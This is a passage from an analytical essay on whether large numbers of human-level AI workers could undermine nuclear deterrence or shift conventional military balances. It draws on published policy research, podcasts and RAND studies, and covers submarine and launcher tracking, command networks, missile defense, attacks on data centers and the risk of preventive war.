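*Lanchester for Cyber* (2013), by Harrison Schramm and Donald Gaver, avoids part of this difficulty by combining Lanchester's equations with a model of how diseases spread. It describes a force that is under fire while malware spreads through its network. This is a sensible way to relate a cyberattack to a battle, but Lanchester's equations still describe the shooting rather than the malware. The number of hackers may matter very little to the spread, because infected machines infect others. If infections double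 every hour, starting with ten times as many infected machines means the malware reaches any given number of machines only about 3.3 hours sooner.

Hughes's salvo model, in which a defender can shoot down only a limited number of incoming missiles, is a closer analogy for an attack on many networks at once. Suppose a defender's staff can investigate 1,000 intrusions a day. They can handle all of them if 900 arrive, but if 5,000 arrive, 4,000 go uninvestigated. Extra AI hackers therefore add nothing until the intrusions exceed the staff's limit, after which they add a great deal. Extra AI defenders raise that limit. The analogy fails when one repair stops many intrusions, because shooting down one missile doesn't stop the others.

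To test any of these equations, researchers would need daily records like those for Kursk, showing how many workers each side used and what each side lost. Attackers and victims both have strong reasons to keep that information secret.

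## Whether mass AI labor could defeat nuclear retaliation

A state that attacks another's nuclear weapons has to destroy or stop almost all of them, because the enemy can fire the rest at the attacker's cities. A spy agency, by contrast, may be satisfied with breaking into four of its thirty targets. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to prevent retaliation. The attacker could destroy the weapons before launch (what strategists call a splendid first strike), disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

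Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. But Govind Pimpale, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), argues that a large lead in AI could end it, perhaps by the mid-2030s. His argument depends mainly on AI engineers making satellites and interceptors much cheaper, and very little on the number of AI analysts.

The United States keeps its nuclear weapons on missiles in silos, on submarines and on bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that drive between hiding places, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Silos have known positions, so an attacker needs no extra analysts to find them, but a huge workforce of AI analysts might help it locate submarines and trucks.

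### How little error a disarming strike allows

If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each of a defender's ten submarines at sea, and the ten results are independent, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one submarine survives. Trucks that carry nuclear missiles make the attacker's task harder because a state can have many more of them than submarines.

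| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 | All of 50 | All of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 35 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.003 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent | 8 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 61 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 95 percent | 90 percent |

A single surviving submarine can do enormous damage. Winter-Levy says a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If it fired 200 and missile defenses stopped 90 percent, 20 would still get through.

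It is doubtful that the ten searches would be independent if copies of one AI model did all the tracking. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the searches would all succeed or fail together. The chance of sinking every submarine would then rise from 60 to 95 percent, but failure would be much worse because all ten would survive.

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy every enemy nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy says most academics think a strike that destroyed 90 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be of little use, since the other 10 percent would devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They also think an American threat to escalate is more credible if the other side believes the United States could limit the damage. By this reasoning,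 AI workers could be valuable even if they only raised the share of weapons destroyed from 80 to 95 percent. How much damage a government would accept is a political question, however well it can track the other side's weapons.

### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Merchant shipping is making the sea noisier while submarines are getting quieter. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another.

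The most straightforward way for AI to help is to combine faint clues. Besides sonar recordings, it could use magnetic readings, since a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and radar images of the slight wake that a submarine may leave on the surface. A large workforce could examine far more of this material than human analysts do now. How much that helps depends on what the sensors have recorded:

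chance of finding a submarine = chance that sensors record a usable trace × chance that someone recognizes it

More workers can raise only the share of recorded traces that analysts recognize. If sensors record a usable trace of 70 percent of submarines and analysts recognize half of those traces, the state finds 35 percent of submarines. Enough AI workers could recognize every trace and raise that to 70 percent. But the chance of finding all ten submarines would still be less than 3 percent, because 0.7¹⁰ is about 0.028. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the state would need sensors that record a usable trace of 99 percent of submarines.

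Watching ports more closely would be one way to make submarines easier to find. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, notes that seeing a submarine leave its base greatly reduces the area to search. That advantage fades quickly because the search area grows with the square of the time since departure. At 10 kilometers an hour, a submarine could be anywhere within 240 kilometers of the port after a day.

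Better coverage would require new hardware. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to detect wakes, and satellites with lasers to detect even stationary submarines within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather. These would provide only occasional sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine. He thinks AI-driven research could enable these drones to operate by themselves. Winter-Levy replies that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and that most have little endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances. More AI pilots on land would not remove these limits.

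Defenders could also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their own forces can protect them and destroy an intruder's sensors. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

Submarines have been easier to find in the past. Between the 1960s and 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale says that the Americans could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. Winter-Levy says they never came close enough to attempt a splendid first strike. Both accounts agree that a defender can fall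 behind for years, although the American advantage in this case came from noise and geography.

### Missile trucks

Mass AI labor should help more with finding truck-mounted launchers. Winter-Levy says the United States probably collects more satellite images, intercepted signals and aircraft data than its analysts can examine, so some launchers may already appear in images that nobody has checked. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argued that too few pictures of launchers exist to train an AI to distinguish them from ordinary trucks. That objection is weaker against human-level AI, since a competent person can learn to recognize a vehicle from a few photographs, and launchers can be photographed when China parades them through Beijing.

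A truck-mounted launcher may move after the attacker finds it and before the missile arrives. At 60 kilometers an hour, it can travel one kilometer a minute, so the attacker has to bombard a circle whose area grows with the square of the delay. The table gives the number of warheads needed to destroy one launcher if each warhead destroys everything within 3 kilometers.

| Time to examine the image | Missile flight time | Area the launcher could be in | Warheads needed |
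|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 25,400 square km | 900 |
| Almost none | 30 minutes | 2,830 square km | 100 |
| Almost none | 10 minutes | 314 square km | 11 |

These figures are rough, and the true numbers would be lower because launchers can't cross every kind of terrain. In this example, AI workers who examined every image at once would cut the number of warheads needed by a factor of nine. Cutting it by another factor of nine would require missiles stationed much closer to the target, or a way to redirect them in flight.

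The defender can make the search harder cheaply and without AI as good as the attacker's. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, decoy trucks and moving at night or under cloud. In a crisis, the defender could also attack satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage.

An attacker that struck by surprise in peacetime would have far less searching to do. In his longer essay, Pimpale points out that Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in garrisons, and that most nuclear states keep only a fraction of their submarines at sea. An attacker might then have to find three submarines instead of ten. If it had a 95 percent chance of sinking each one, it would have an 86 percent chance of sinking all three. But it would also have to destroy the silos, garrisons and bases before the defender's leaders could order a launch, and doing that depends more on fast weapons than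 on analysts. The defender could make such an attack much harder by sending more submarines and trucks out on patrol.

### Command networks

AI hackers could do more against command networks than AI analysts could against submarines. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command and control, though the hardest to assess. The American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of a launch, radars, command posts and communications links. A large AI workforce could search many of them for flaws at once.

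Redundancy protects the defender because the order to retaliate has to get through only once. If it can travel by six independent routes and the attackers have an 80 percent chance of blocking each, they have only a 26 percent chance of blocking all six. More hackers may increase the chance of blocking routes with flaws they can reach, but not a route that uses no vulnerable computer. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the simplicity of nuclear weapons may protect them. The weapons are not connected to networks, so attackers can't hack them directly, although the systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable.

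The main advantage of having many hackers is that they can make repeated attempts, but this is much riskier against a nuclear network. A company that detects an intruder repairs the flaw, whereas a government that finds one in its nuclear network may think an attack has begun. For the same reason, the attacker can't test its malware on the real network. It has to practice on a replica, which can only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the network's design, one of the enemy's most closely guarded secrets.

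Hackers also cannot reach some command posts. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit, and airborne command posts, which are hard to track from the ground because of the Earth's curvature.

Even cutting a government off completely from its nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, for a similar purpose. Accounts of it differ. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, most say that if Perimeter detected an attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the launch order. Attacking the command network to prevent a launch could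 therefore trigger one.

Hackers could be more useful for causing a short delay. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. False or missing data from warning systems could make leaders hesitate longer. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also suggests that an attack on command networks would more realistically give the attacker minutes or hours to hunt for the remaining weapons. That delay would be much less useful if the attacker still could not find the defender's submarines.

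### Missile defense

A missile from Russia or China would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, traveling through space at around 20 times the speed of sound. The defense has to track it, tell its warheads from decoys and hit the warheads. Better software could help with all of this, but a human-level AI examining radar data at human speed would have little time to contribute. The supply of interceptors is a more basic limit.

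According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the defenders fired four at each warhead, they would stop it about 96 percent of the time, assuming the shots were independent. They could then engage only 11 warheads, many fewer than a single surviving submarine could launch. Even if the enemy used no decoys, the defenders would stop all 11 about 63 percent of the time.

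A state could put interceptors in orbit to stop missiles before they release their warheads and decoys. Most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, so the state would need very many. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and many times more for a modern missile that accelerates faster.

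Pimpale has in mind a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors. If the number needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles launched together from one place, that constellation could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s. If a faster missile needed five times as many interceptors, the same constellation could stop only about 12, fewer than the 16 missiles on a modern Russian submarine. This partly supports Pimpale's argument, because such a system could stop a few missiles left after a successful first strike, but it would be far too small to defeat a large arsenal.

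Cost is another obstacle to missile defense. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Attackers can usually add decoys more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors. They could also avoid missile defense by smuggling in a bomb or using an underwater weapon such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

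### Pimpale's argument from cheaper engineering

Pimpale thinks deterrence has lasted because the systems needed to defeat it cost too much. He uses what he calls the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what each side must spend to cancel out the other's next weapon. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If the interceptor cost only $100,000, defending would be cheaper than attacking.

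He expects AI to produce this change by taking over most of the mental work in designing and making military equipment. The leading state could then afford satellites, underwater drones and interceptors on a scale nobody can today. The AI systems he describes are not necessarily superintelligent, but they can do nearly all low-expertise office work and most programming, work around the clock and share information easily.

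Much of this argument depends on the number of workers, though here the workers are engineers. Pimpale says most of the technologies already exist in some form, so a state with enough competent human engineers could in principle design the same equipment. But he also assumes that the AIs work significantly faster than people, which is a gain in quality. He accepts that beyond some point, more intelligence would not speed up research, because people would still have to run the physical experiments.

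The most uncertain part is how far costs would fall. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. Production makes up the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research, development, sales and administration for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of about two to three. For a tenfold fall, the companies would also have to cut production costs to between a third and a fifth of their current level.

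Some of that may be possible, because production also involves office work and bought-in parts. Pimpale's example is a star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand, because few customers share the expense of designing and testing it. But a state that ordered 100,000 interceptors would already be spreading the design cost over all of them, so making the design free would reduce the price of each one much less than it would for a company that builds a few dozen rockets.

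His interceptor example also requires a hundredfold fall in cost, from $10 million to $100,000, but he forecasts a fall of only about tenfold. At a tenfold reduction, an interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile. That would reduce the defender's cost disadvantage but not reverse it, especially if the defender also had to shoot at decoys.

Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to develop the ability to disarm a nuclear rival. The rival could use that time to build silos, submarines and decoys, disrupt the leader's chip supply or sabotage its AI training. He argues that a state with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. That may be true of equipment that takes new research to defeat. The argument is less convincing for tunnels and decoy trucks, which he admits a defender could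 build fairly quickly.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* applies a similar argument to different countries, but assumes AI far better than humans. It concludes that the United States probably could not defeat China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has many warheads but little AI, so it might fall so far behind economically that it collapsed politically, as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm. The essay describes nuclear weapons as a way to buy time, which helps a weaker state only if it can use that time to develop AI and better protection. Some of the possibilities it raises, such as self-replicating factories and AI that can manipulate foreign leaders, go well beyond running more human-level AI workers.

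### AI that helps the hider

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI may help states hide their weapons more than it helps others find them. He calls AI systems that create confusion "fog-of-war machines". According to Insight Turkey, they would combine methods such as deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to exploit gaps in an enemy's perception. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts Geist's view with that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who think superintelligence could make a disarming strike possible.

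RAND's 2026 report on AI and warfare discusses the argument. According to ScienceBlog, the report examines four contests, including hiding versus finding. It advises the US military to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience", as quoted in a notice from MIT's Security Studies Program.

An earlier War on the Rocks article by Geist and Marjory Blumenthal illustrates how such deception might work. It describes a computer-generated picture that resembles a room but contains no recognizable objects. A military could try to create the same effect in an enemy's sensor data by arranging decoys, fake radio traffic and real equipment so that neither people nor machines could make sense of the scene.

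Human-level AI workers could help a defender hide its launchers on a large scale. They could plan a separate route for every truck, write believable radio messages for a hundred imaginary units and study the defender's own satellite images for signs that give a real launcher away. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, adds that a defender knows its own forces better than the attacker does. It can test many countermeasures in simulations, while the attacker must plan without knowing which ones it will face. The same number of workers may therefore achieve more by hiding weapons than by searching for them.

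An earlier RAND study provides some evidence on the other side. It found that attacks designed to hide objects from AI recognition systems were harder to use in practice than academic research implied. Attackers had to know a lot about the system, and combining different kinds of sensors made deception less effective, since a painted pattern that confuses a camera may not affect a radar. But the study concerned attacks that exploit weaknesses in AI systems, and it found that simpler methods of hiding were often cheaper and more effective. A well-made decoy has to mislead the sensors, so it may also fool people.

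### Is combining sensor data too hard for computers?

Geist gives two reasons why more data won't remove the fog of war. First, the data may be wrong, and an analyst who doesn't know which reports are false needs some theory about which to ignore. Second, many different arrangements of forces may fit the same sensor readings, and the work of finding the right one can grow faster than any increase in computing power. The RAND report makes the same point when it describes combining data from many sensors as NP-hard.

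The label "NP-hard" describes only a problem's hardest cases, and most cases that arise in practice may still be easy. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also NP-hard, yet researchers have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. If ten missile trucks are on separate roads 100 kilometers apart, each new sighting plausibly matches only one truck, and an ordinary computer can keep track of them. Lin raises this objection himself, saying that a system could work well if its designers had good reason to believe commanders would never face the worst case.

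An enemy can deliberately create difficult cases, so the worst case matters more in war than in route planning. For example, a launcher and nine identical decoys might drive into a tunnel and come out in a different order. All 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to match the vehicles that went in with those that came out fit the evidence equally well, so even a perfect computer would give each vehicle a 10 percent chance of being the launcher. Geist's point about unreliable or missing information explains this problem better than computational hardness does.

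Lin's second objection is that approximate answers are often much easier to calculate and may be good enough. A method that finds 95 percent of enemy vehicles would be excellent in a conventional war, but in a disarming strike the missing 5 percent could destroy the attacker's cities. A guarantee that an answer is close to the best one may not help either, because it usually refers to how well the overall estimate fits the data, and an estimate can fit almost perfectly while placing one launcher in the wrong valley.

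Computational hardness is therefore weak evidence that deterrence will survive. The defender's ability to deceive is stronger evidence, because it creates doubt that extra computing can't remove. If there is a 10 percent chance that the defender has fooled the attacker's whole search, the attacker's chance of success can't exceed 90 percent, however confident its analysts are about each target. The attacker also has no reliable way to learn whether the figure is 10 percent or 40 percent, because it can't rehearse the strike.

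Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it and be sure enough to act. Agreement among a million more AI workers might increase the president's confidence, but it would be poor evidence that they were right if they were copies of the same model.

### What a frightened state might do

A state can also become more dangerous because it fears a disarming strike that its rival could not carry out. Kallenborn argues that even the possibility of a brief first-strike opportunity is destabilizing, because in a crisis neither side knows how much of its nuclear force the other has found.

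Mass AI analysis could worsen this problem more than new weapons would. Winter-Levy notes that other states would notice if a rival filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defense system, and would have time to respond. They might not notice if it got much better at analyzing data it already collected. A government could run a million more AI analysts in existing data centers without its rivals knowing whether they had found anything. If the search failed, the government would also struggle to convince its rivals of that, because proving it would mean revealing what its sensors can detect.

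The obvious response is to disperse the weapons by sending out the trucks and submarines that carry them. This makes them harder to destroy, especially in the kind of surprise peacetime attack that Pimpale describes. But it can look like preparation for war. Kallenborn gives the example of a Russian official who sees American bombers leave their bases and has to decide whether the United States fears an attack or is about to launch one. Dispersal also causes accidents, particularly if crews drive nuclear missiles faster to avoid detection.

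A frightened state could also build more warheads and decoys. This strengthens its ability to retaliate, but the rival may see the larger arsenal as a threat and expand its own. Winter-Levy compares the result to the Cold War, when deterrence survived but came with an expensive arms race and deep distrust on both sides.

Launch on warning is more dangerous because the defender fires when its sensors report incoming missiles, before any have landed, and the report may be wrong. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. A state that expected to lose its silos within ten minutes would leave less time for that kind of judgment.

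Governments might also share the authority to launch, so that killing one leader would not prevent retaliation. Goldstein and Salib suggest the United States could do this if it feared assassination by drones, and that more states might build systems that launch automatically unless someone regularly cancels the order. These measures would make a first strike less attractive but raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

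*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways if they are confident their nuclear forces would survive an attack. Military leaders usually want to control escalation themselves, and they have good reasons to distrust a warning system untested against a real nuclear attack. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control such decisions. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that nuclear states have not agreed on what human involvement means or how to enforce it.

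## Conventional force balances and how rivals would respond

A state that can't disarm a nuclear rival might still beat it in a limited conventional war, for example over an island. Winning such a war doesn't require the near-perfect success that a disarming strike does, so moderate gains from AI workers could matter more. But AI workers affect the result only by adding to the ships, missiles and soldiers that do the fighting, or by making them more effective.

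The political scientist James Fearon doubts that this would happen quickly. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he imagines that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work, has brilliant ideas for drone swarms. People would still have to build factories, set up production and make countless small policy decisions, and the armed forces would then have to learn to use the drones. People in different parts of the organizations involved have different goals and information, so even an excellent plan would take time to carry out.

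### From a plan to a sunk ship

| Step | What extra AI workers could do | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Examine every image and signal | Satellites, radars and drones in the right places |
| Links | Reroute messages and repair software | Working radios, cables and satellites |
| Munitions | Match each missile to a target | Missiles and launchers |
| Factories | Design parts and plan production | Machine tools, explosives and skilled hands |
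| Fuel and transport | Schedule deliveries | Fuel, trucks, ships and ports |
| Trained units | Write orders and design exercises | Soldiers with time to practice |

The step with the least capacity limits the whole chain. Suppose China sends 200 ships to land an army on Taiwan. Forty carry troops, and the rest are escorts and decoys. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, so a ship moving at 25 kilometers an hour needs about five hours to cross. Taiwan's sensors can detect every ship, but its human analysts can pick out only four troop ships an hour. Sinking a troop ship takes four missiles on average, because the escorts shoot some down.

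| Troop ships sunk | 100 missiles | 200 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts only | 20 | 20 |
| Enough AI workers to identify every ship at once | 25 | 40 |

In this invented example, AI workers alone let Taiwan sink five more ships. Buying another hundred missiles without AI workers sinks no more ships, but doing both doubles the number sunk. Once Taiwan has enough AI workers to identify all 40 troop ships, adding more makes no difference. If China destroyed the radars before sailing, the AI workers would have nothing to examine.

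China could use AI workers too. Fearon suggests that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. American bases there are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, so the gain would come mainly from finding mobile missile launchers and ships at sea.

A blockade could last for months, so production matters more than it would in a surprise landing. If AI engineers helped a factory raise its output from 20 to 30 missiles a month, the defender would have 60 extra missiles after six months, but almost none in time for a surprise landing. Suppose China has enough patrol ships to stop and search 20 merchant ships a day. AI workers could track every ship bound for Taiwan and choose the 20 with the most important cargo, but the patrol ships still could not search more than 20 a day. Taiwan could use AI workers to plan convoys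 and ration electricity, but it imports almost all its fuel and would still need the tankers to arrive.

AI hackers could slow an enemy's supplies without using ships. In a game described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent playing China disrupted the contractors that American military logistics depends on. It then attacked the AI-enabled software used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. The game shows that logistics is a plausible target, but not how much damage hackers could do in a real war.

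Fearon argues that hacking could make both sides less willing to start a complicated operation, since neither would know whether the other had penetrated its systems. But if only one side could clear all intruders from its own networks while disabling the enemy's networks, its conventional forces could gain a great deal in the short run. He guesses that once both sides have AGI, it will generally favor defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground, exposed to better sensors and weapons. Ships crossing a strait are at least as exposed.

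### Wonder weapons and gradual shifts

Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, discussed the effects of AGI on military power before a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers "at the touch of a button". Each programmer in his example is as good as the top 1 percent of humans, so a million copies would greatly improve the quality of programming as well as increase the number of programmers.

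Mitre distinguished two ways AGI could change military power. One is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. The other is a broader shift as many armed forces adopt AGI, which could change the contest between hiding and finding, the value of mass compared with precision, or how far commanders centralize control.

Mass deployment of human-level AI looks much more like the gradual shift. The number of AI workers grows as a state obtains more chips, and each does a kind of work that people already do. Hacking is a partial exception because the victim could experience it as a sudden attack. A state could spend months secretly gaining access to thousands of networks and then disable many of them on one day.

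Citing Horowitz's work on how military innovations spread, Mitre told the senators that adopting a technology has mattered more than being first to invent it. For example, Britain used tanks first, in 1916, but in 1940 Germany defeated the French and British armies with fewer tanks, largely because it organized them better. Similarly, a state that gets AI workers a year before its rival could still be ready later, if it needs five years to reorganize its forces and the rival needs only three. In a video published with the testimony, Mitre advises the government to let military operators experiment with AI and to give them the computing power and networks they need to do so.

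RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a disagreement over whether rivals would invest and imitate until an early lead disappeared, or whether AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could let the leader entrench its position permanently. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the AGI collection, expect major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. This is an assumption, but it is more plausible for human-level AI than for a secret breakthrough, because rivals can already download fairly capable models. Vaynman and Volpe also think a temporary leader would be unsure how large or lasting its lead was, which should discourage dramatic action.

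### How rivals could catch up or protect themselves

A rival's most direct response is to run its own AI workers. If it has chips, it could download a model such as Kimi K2.6 instead of developing one. It would still have to adapt the model to its military data, and a model that does well on general tests may be poor at identifying ships.

The rival also doesn't need to match the leader's number of AI workers in some tasks. If 1,000 AI workers can identify every ship crossing the strait, a state with 14,000 has no advantage in that task over one with 1,000. The larger workforce would matter more in hacking thousands of networks or designing many weapons at once. A rival might therefore concentrate its workers on a few bottlenecks and accept being outnumbered elsewhere.

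Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the collection, suggests that China might deliberately follow the United States, letting American companies make the expensive discoveries, stealing what it could and trying to put the technology to better use. Mueller notes that a Chinese attack on American AI companies would be counterproductive under this strategy, because it would damage the research China hoped to copy.

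A rival could also make its forces harder to find and destroy. Fearon argues that the United States and its partners could protect their conventional missiles as nuclear states protect theirs, by putting them on submarines, bombers and trucks. AI analysts might find more of these weapons, but the owner would need only enough of them to survive to keep damaging the attacker. Backup communications would likewise help its forces keep operating if hackers disrupted the main network. Such changes take time, so the leader's advantage would be greatest while its rival was still moving missiles out of fixed bases and training crews.

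### Data centers as targets

A single 100-megawatt data center could run between about 125,000 and two million AI workers, based on Epoch AI's low and middle estimates for OpenAI. The building is easy to find on satellite images, and its cooling equipment and generators often stand outside.

Drones hit data centers in the Gulf during the US-Israel-Iran war in 2026. Amazon said drones directly struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third site in Bahrain, according to AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* dates the attacks to March 1 and reports that they knocked out two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's Emirati region. The damage disrupted both power and computing.

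*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes the effects on banks, payment systems and delivery apps. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately attacked the Bahrain site to learn how such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence tasks that use Claude, but nobody has publicly established whether the strikes interrupted any of it. *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (w.media, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain. Amazon's public status page did not confirm this.

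The March attacks are strong evidence that commercial data centers are within reach of cheap weapons, but we cannot infer from them how much military AI work such attacks could stop. Sam Winter-Levy pointed out to the Financial Times, in a remark Kahn quotes, that destroying some of the cooling units can take a data center fully offline. An attacker can therefore do a lot of damage without hitting the chips. But the owner may be able to replace cooling units faster than chips.

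A large country can recover more easily from attacks on its data centers. If the United States used a tenth of its biggest companies' computing power for military work, an enemy would have to disable more than nine-tenths of the total before too little remained for that work. The government could move the work to other data centers if it kept copies of its models and data there and the networks between them still worked. But only some centers are secure enough to handle secret intelligence, so an enemy might need to hit far fewer. A small state with two large data centers would have even fewer places to move the work.

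Attackers could also cut the undersea cables or satellite links that Taiwan would need to use AI workers in the United States, which could isolate Taiwan without damaging any chips. Kahn reports a warning from Zachary Kallenborn that remote control of drones could widen local wars, because an enemy might strike command centers and data centers far from the battlefield. Foreign data centers therefore offer only partial protection, since using them could bring their host country into the war.

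Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could prevent a race for dominance through AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines it as rivals responding to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance with preventive sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from RAND's work on AGI, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. It also finds no obvious point at which a state should attack. Choosing when to attack is even harder when the threat is a growing AI workforce rather than a single breakthrough, because the workforce may grow one rack of chips at a time.

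Mueller adds that an attacker who expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation, though attacks small enough to conceal usually do less damage. The threat of a similar attack in return might also fail to deter a weaker state from attacking a data center, because a state with one AI worker for every fourteen its rival has could gain from an exchange of attacks that destroyed a large part of both workforces.

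### Fearon's commitment problem

A state that expects its rival to become much stronger may be tempted to fight before that happens. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon called this a commitment problem. War can break out even when both sides would be better off with a peaceful agreement, because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100, and each would suffer losses worth 10 in a war. A has a 60 percent chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A on average, and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good for both sides as fighting.

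But B is building a force of AI workers that will reduce A's chance of winning to 30 percent in five years. Fighting will then be worth 70 − 10 = 60 to B, so B will refuse to leave A with more than 40. If we ignore what A would enjoy in the meantime, A does better by fighting now, for an average of 50, than by waiting for at most 40. B could promise to let A keep 55 forever, and both would prefer that to war, but nothing would make B keep the promise once it was stronger. In this example, A is tempted to fight because it expects to lose more bargaining power (30) than the two sides' combined losses from war (20).

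The speed of change matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning fell by two percentage points a year, A would lose little by waiting another year and could still fight later. Gradual growth in B's AI workforce should therefore give A less reason to attack than news that B is about to deploy a decisive weapon. With nuclear weapons, the losses from war would also be far greater than the 10 in this example. A limited strike on data centers might seem to risk smaller losses, but it would only delay B, which could rebuild them and restart its software elsewhere.

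In his 2025 chapter, Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely seize large amounts of territory from a nuclear power. Leaders who agree have less reason to fight early. Mueller warns that leaders' beliefs may matter more than the facts, and compares the danger to Japan's desperate decision to go to war in 1941. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what could push a state towards such an attack. The newsletter Import AI summarizes RAND's answer on whether the race makes war more likely: "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

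### What participants did in policy exercises

RAND has run a series of simulated crises to test how people reason about an AI race. Participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials that recommends actions to the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots.

Participants first received intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, they learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support. They had to judge whether to believe the technical claims, what could speed up American companies and how dangerous it would be for China to get there first. Many recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and some discussed giving companies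 access to classified data.

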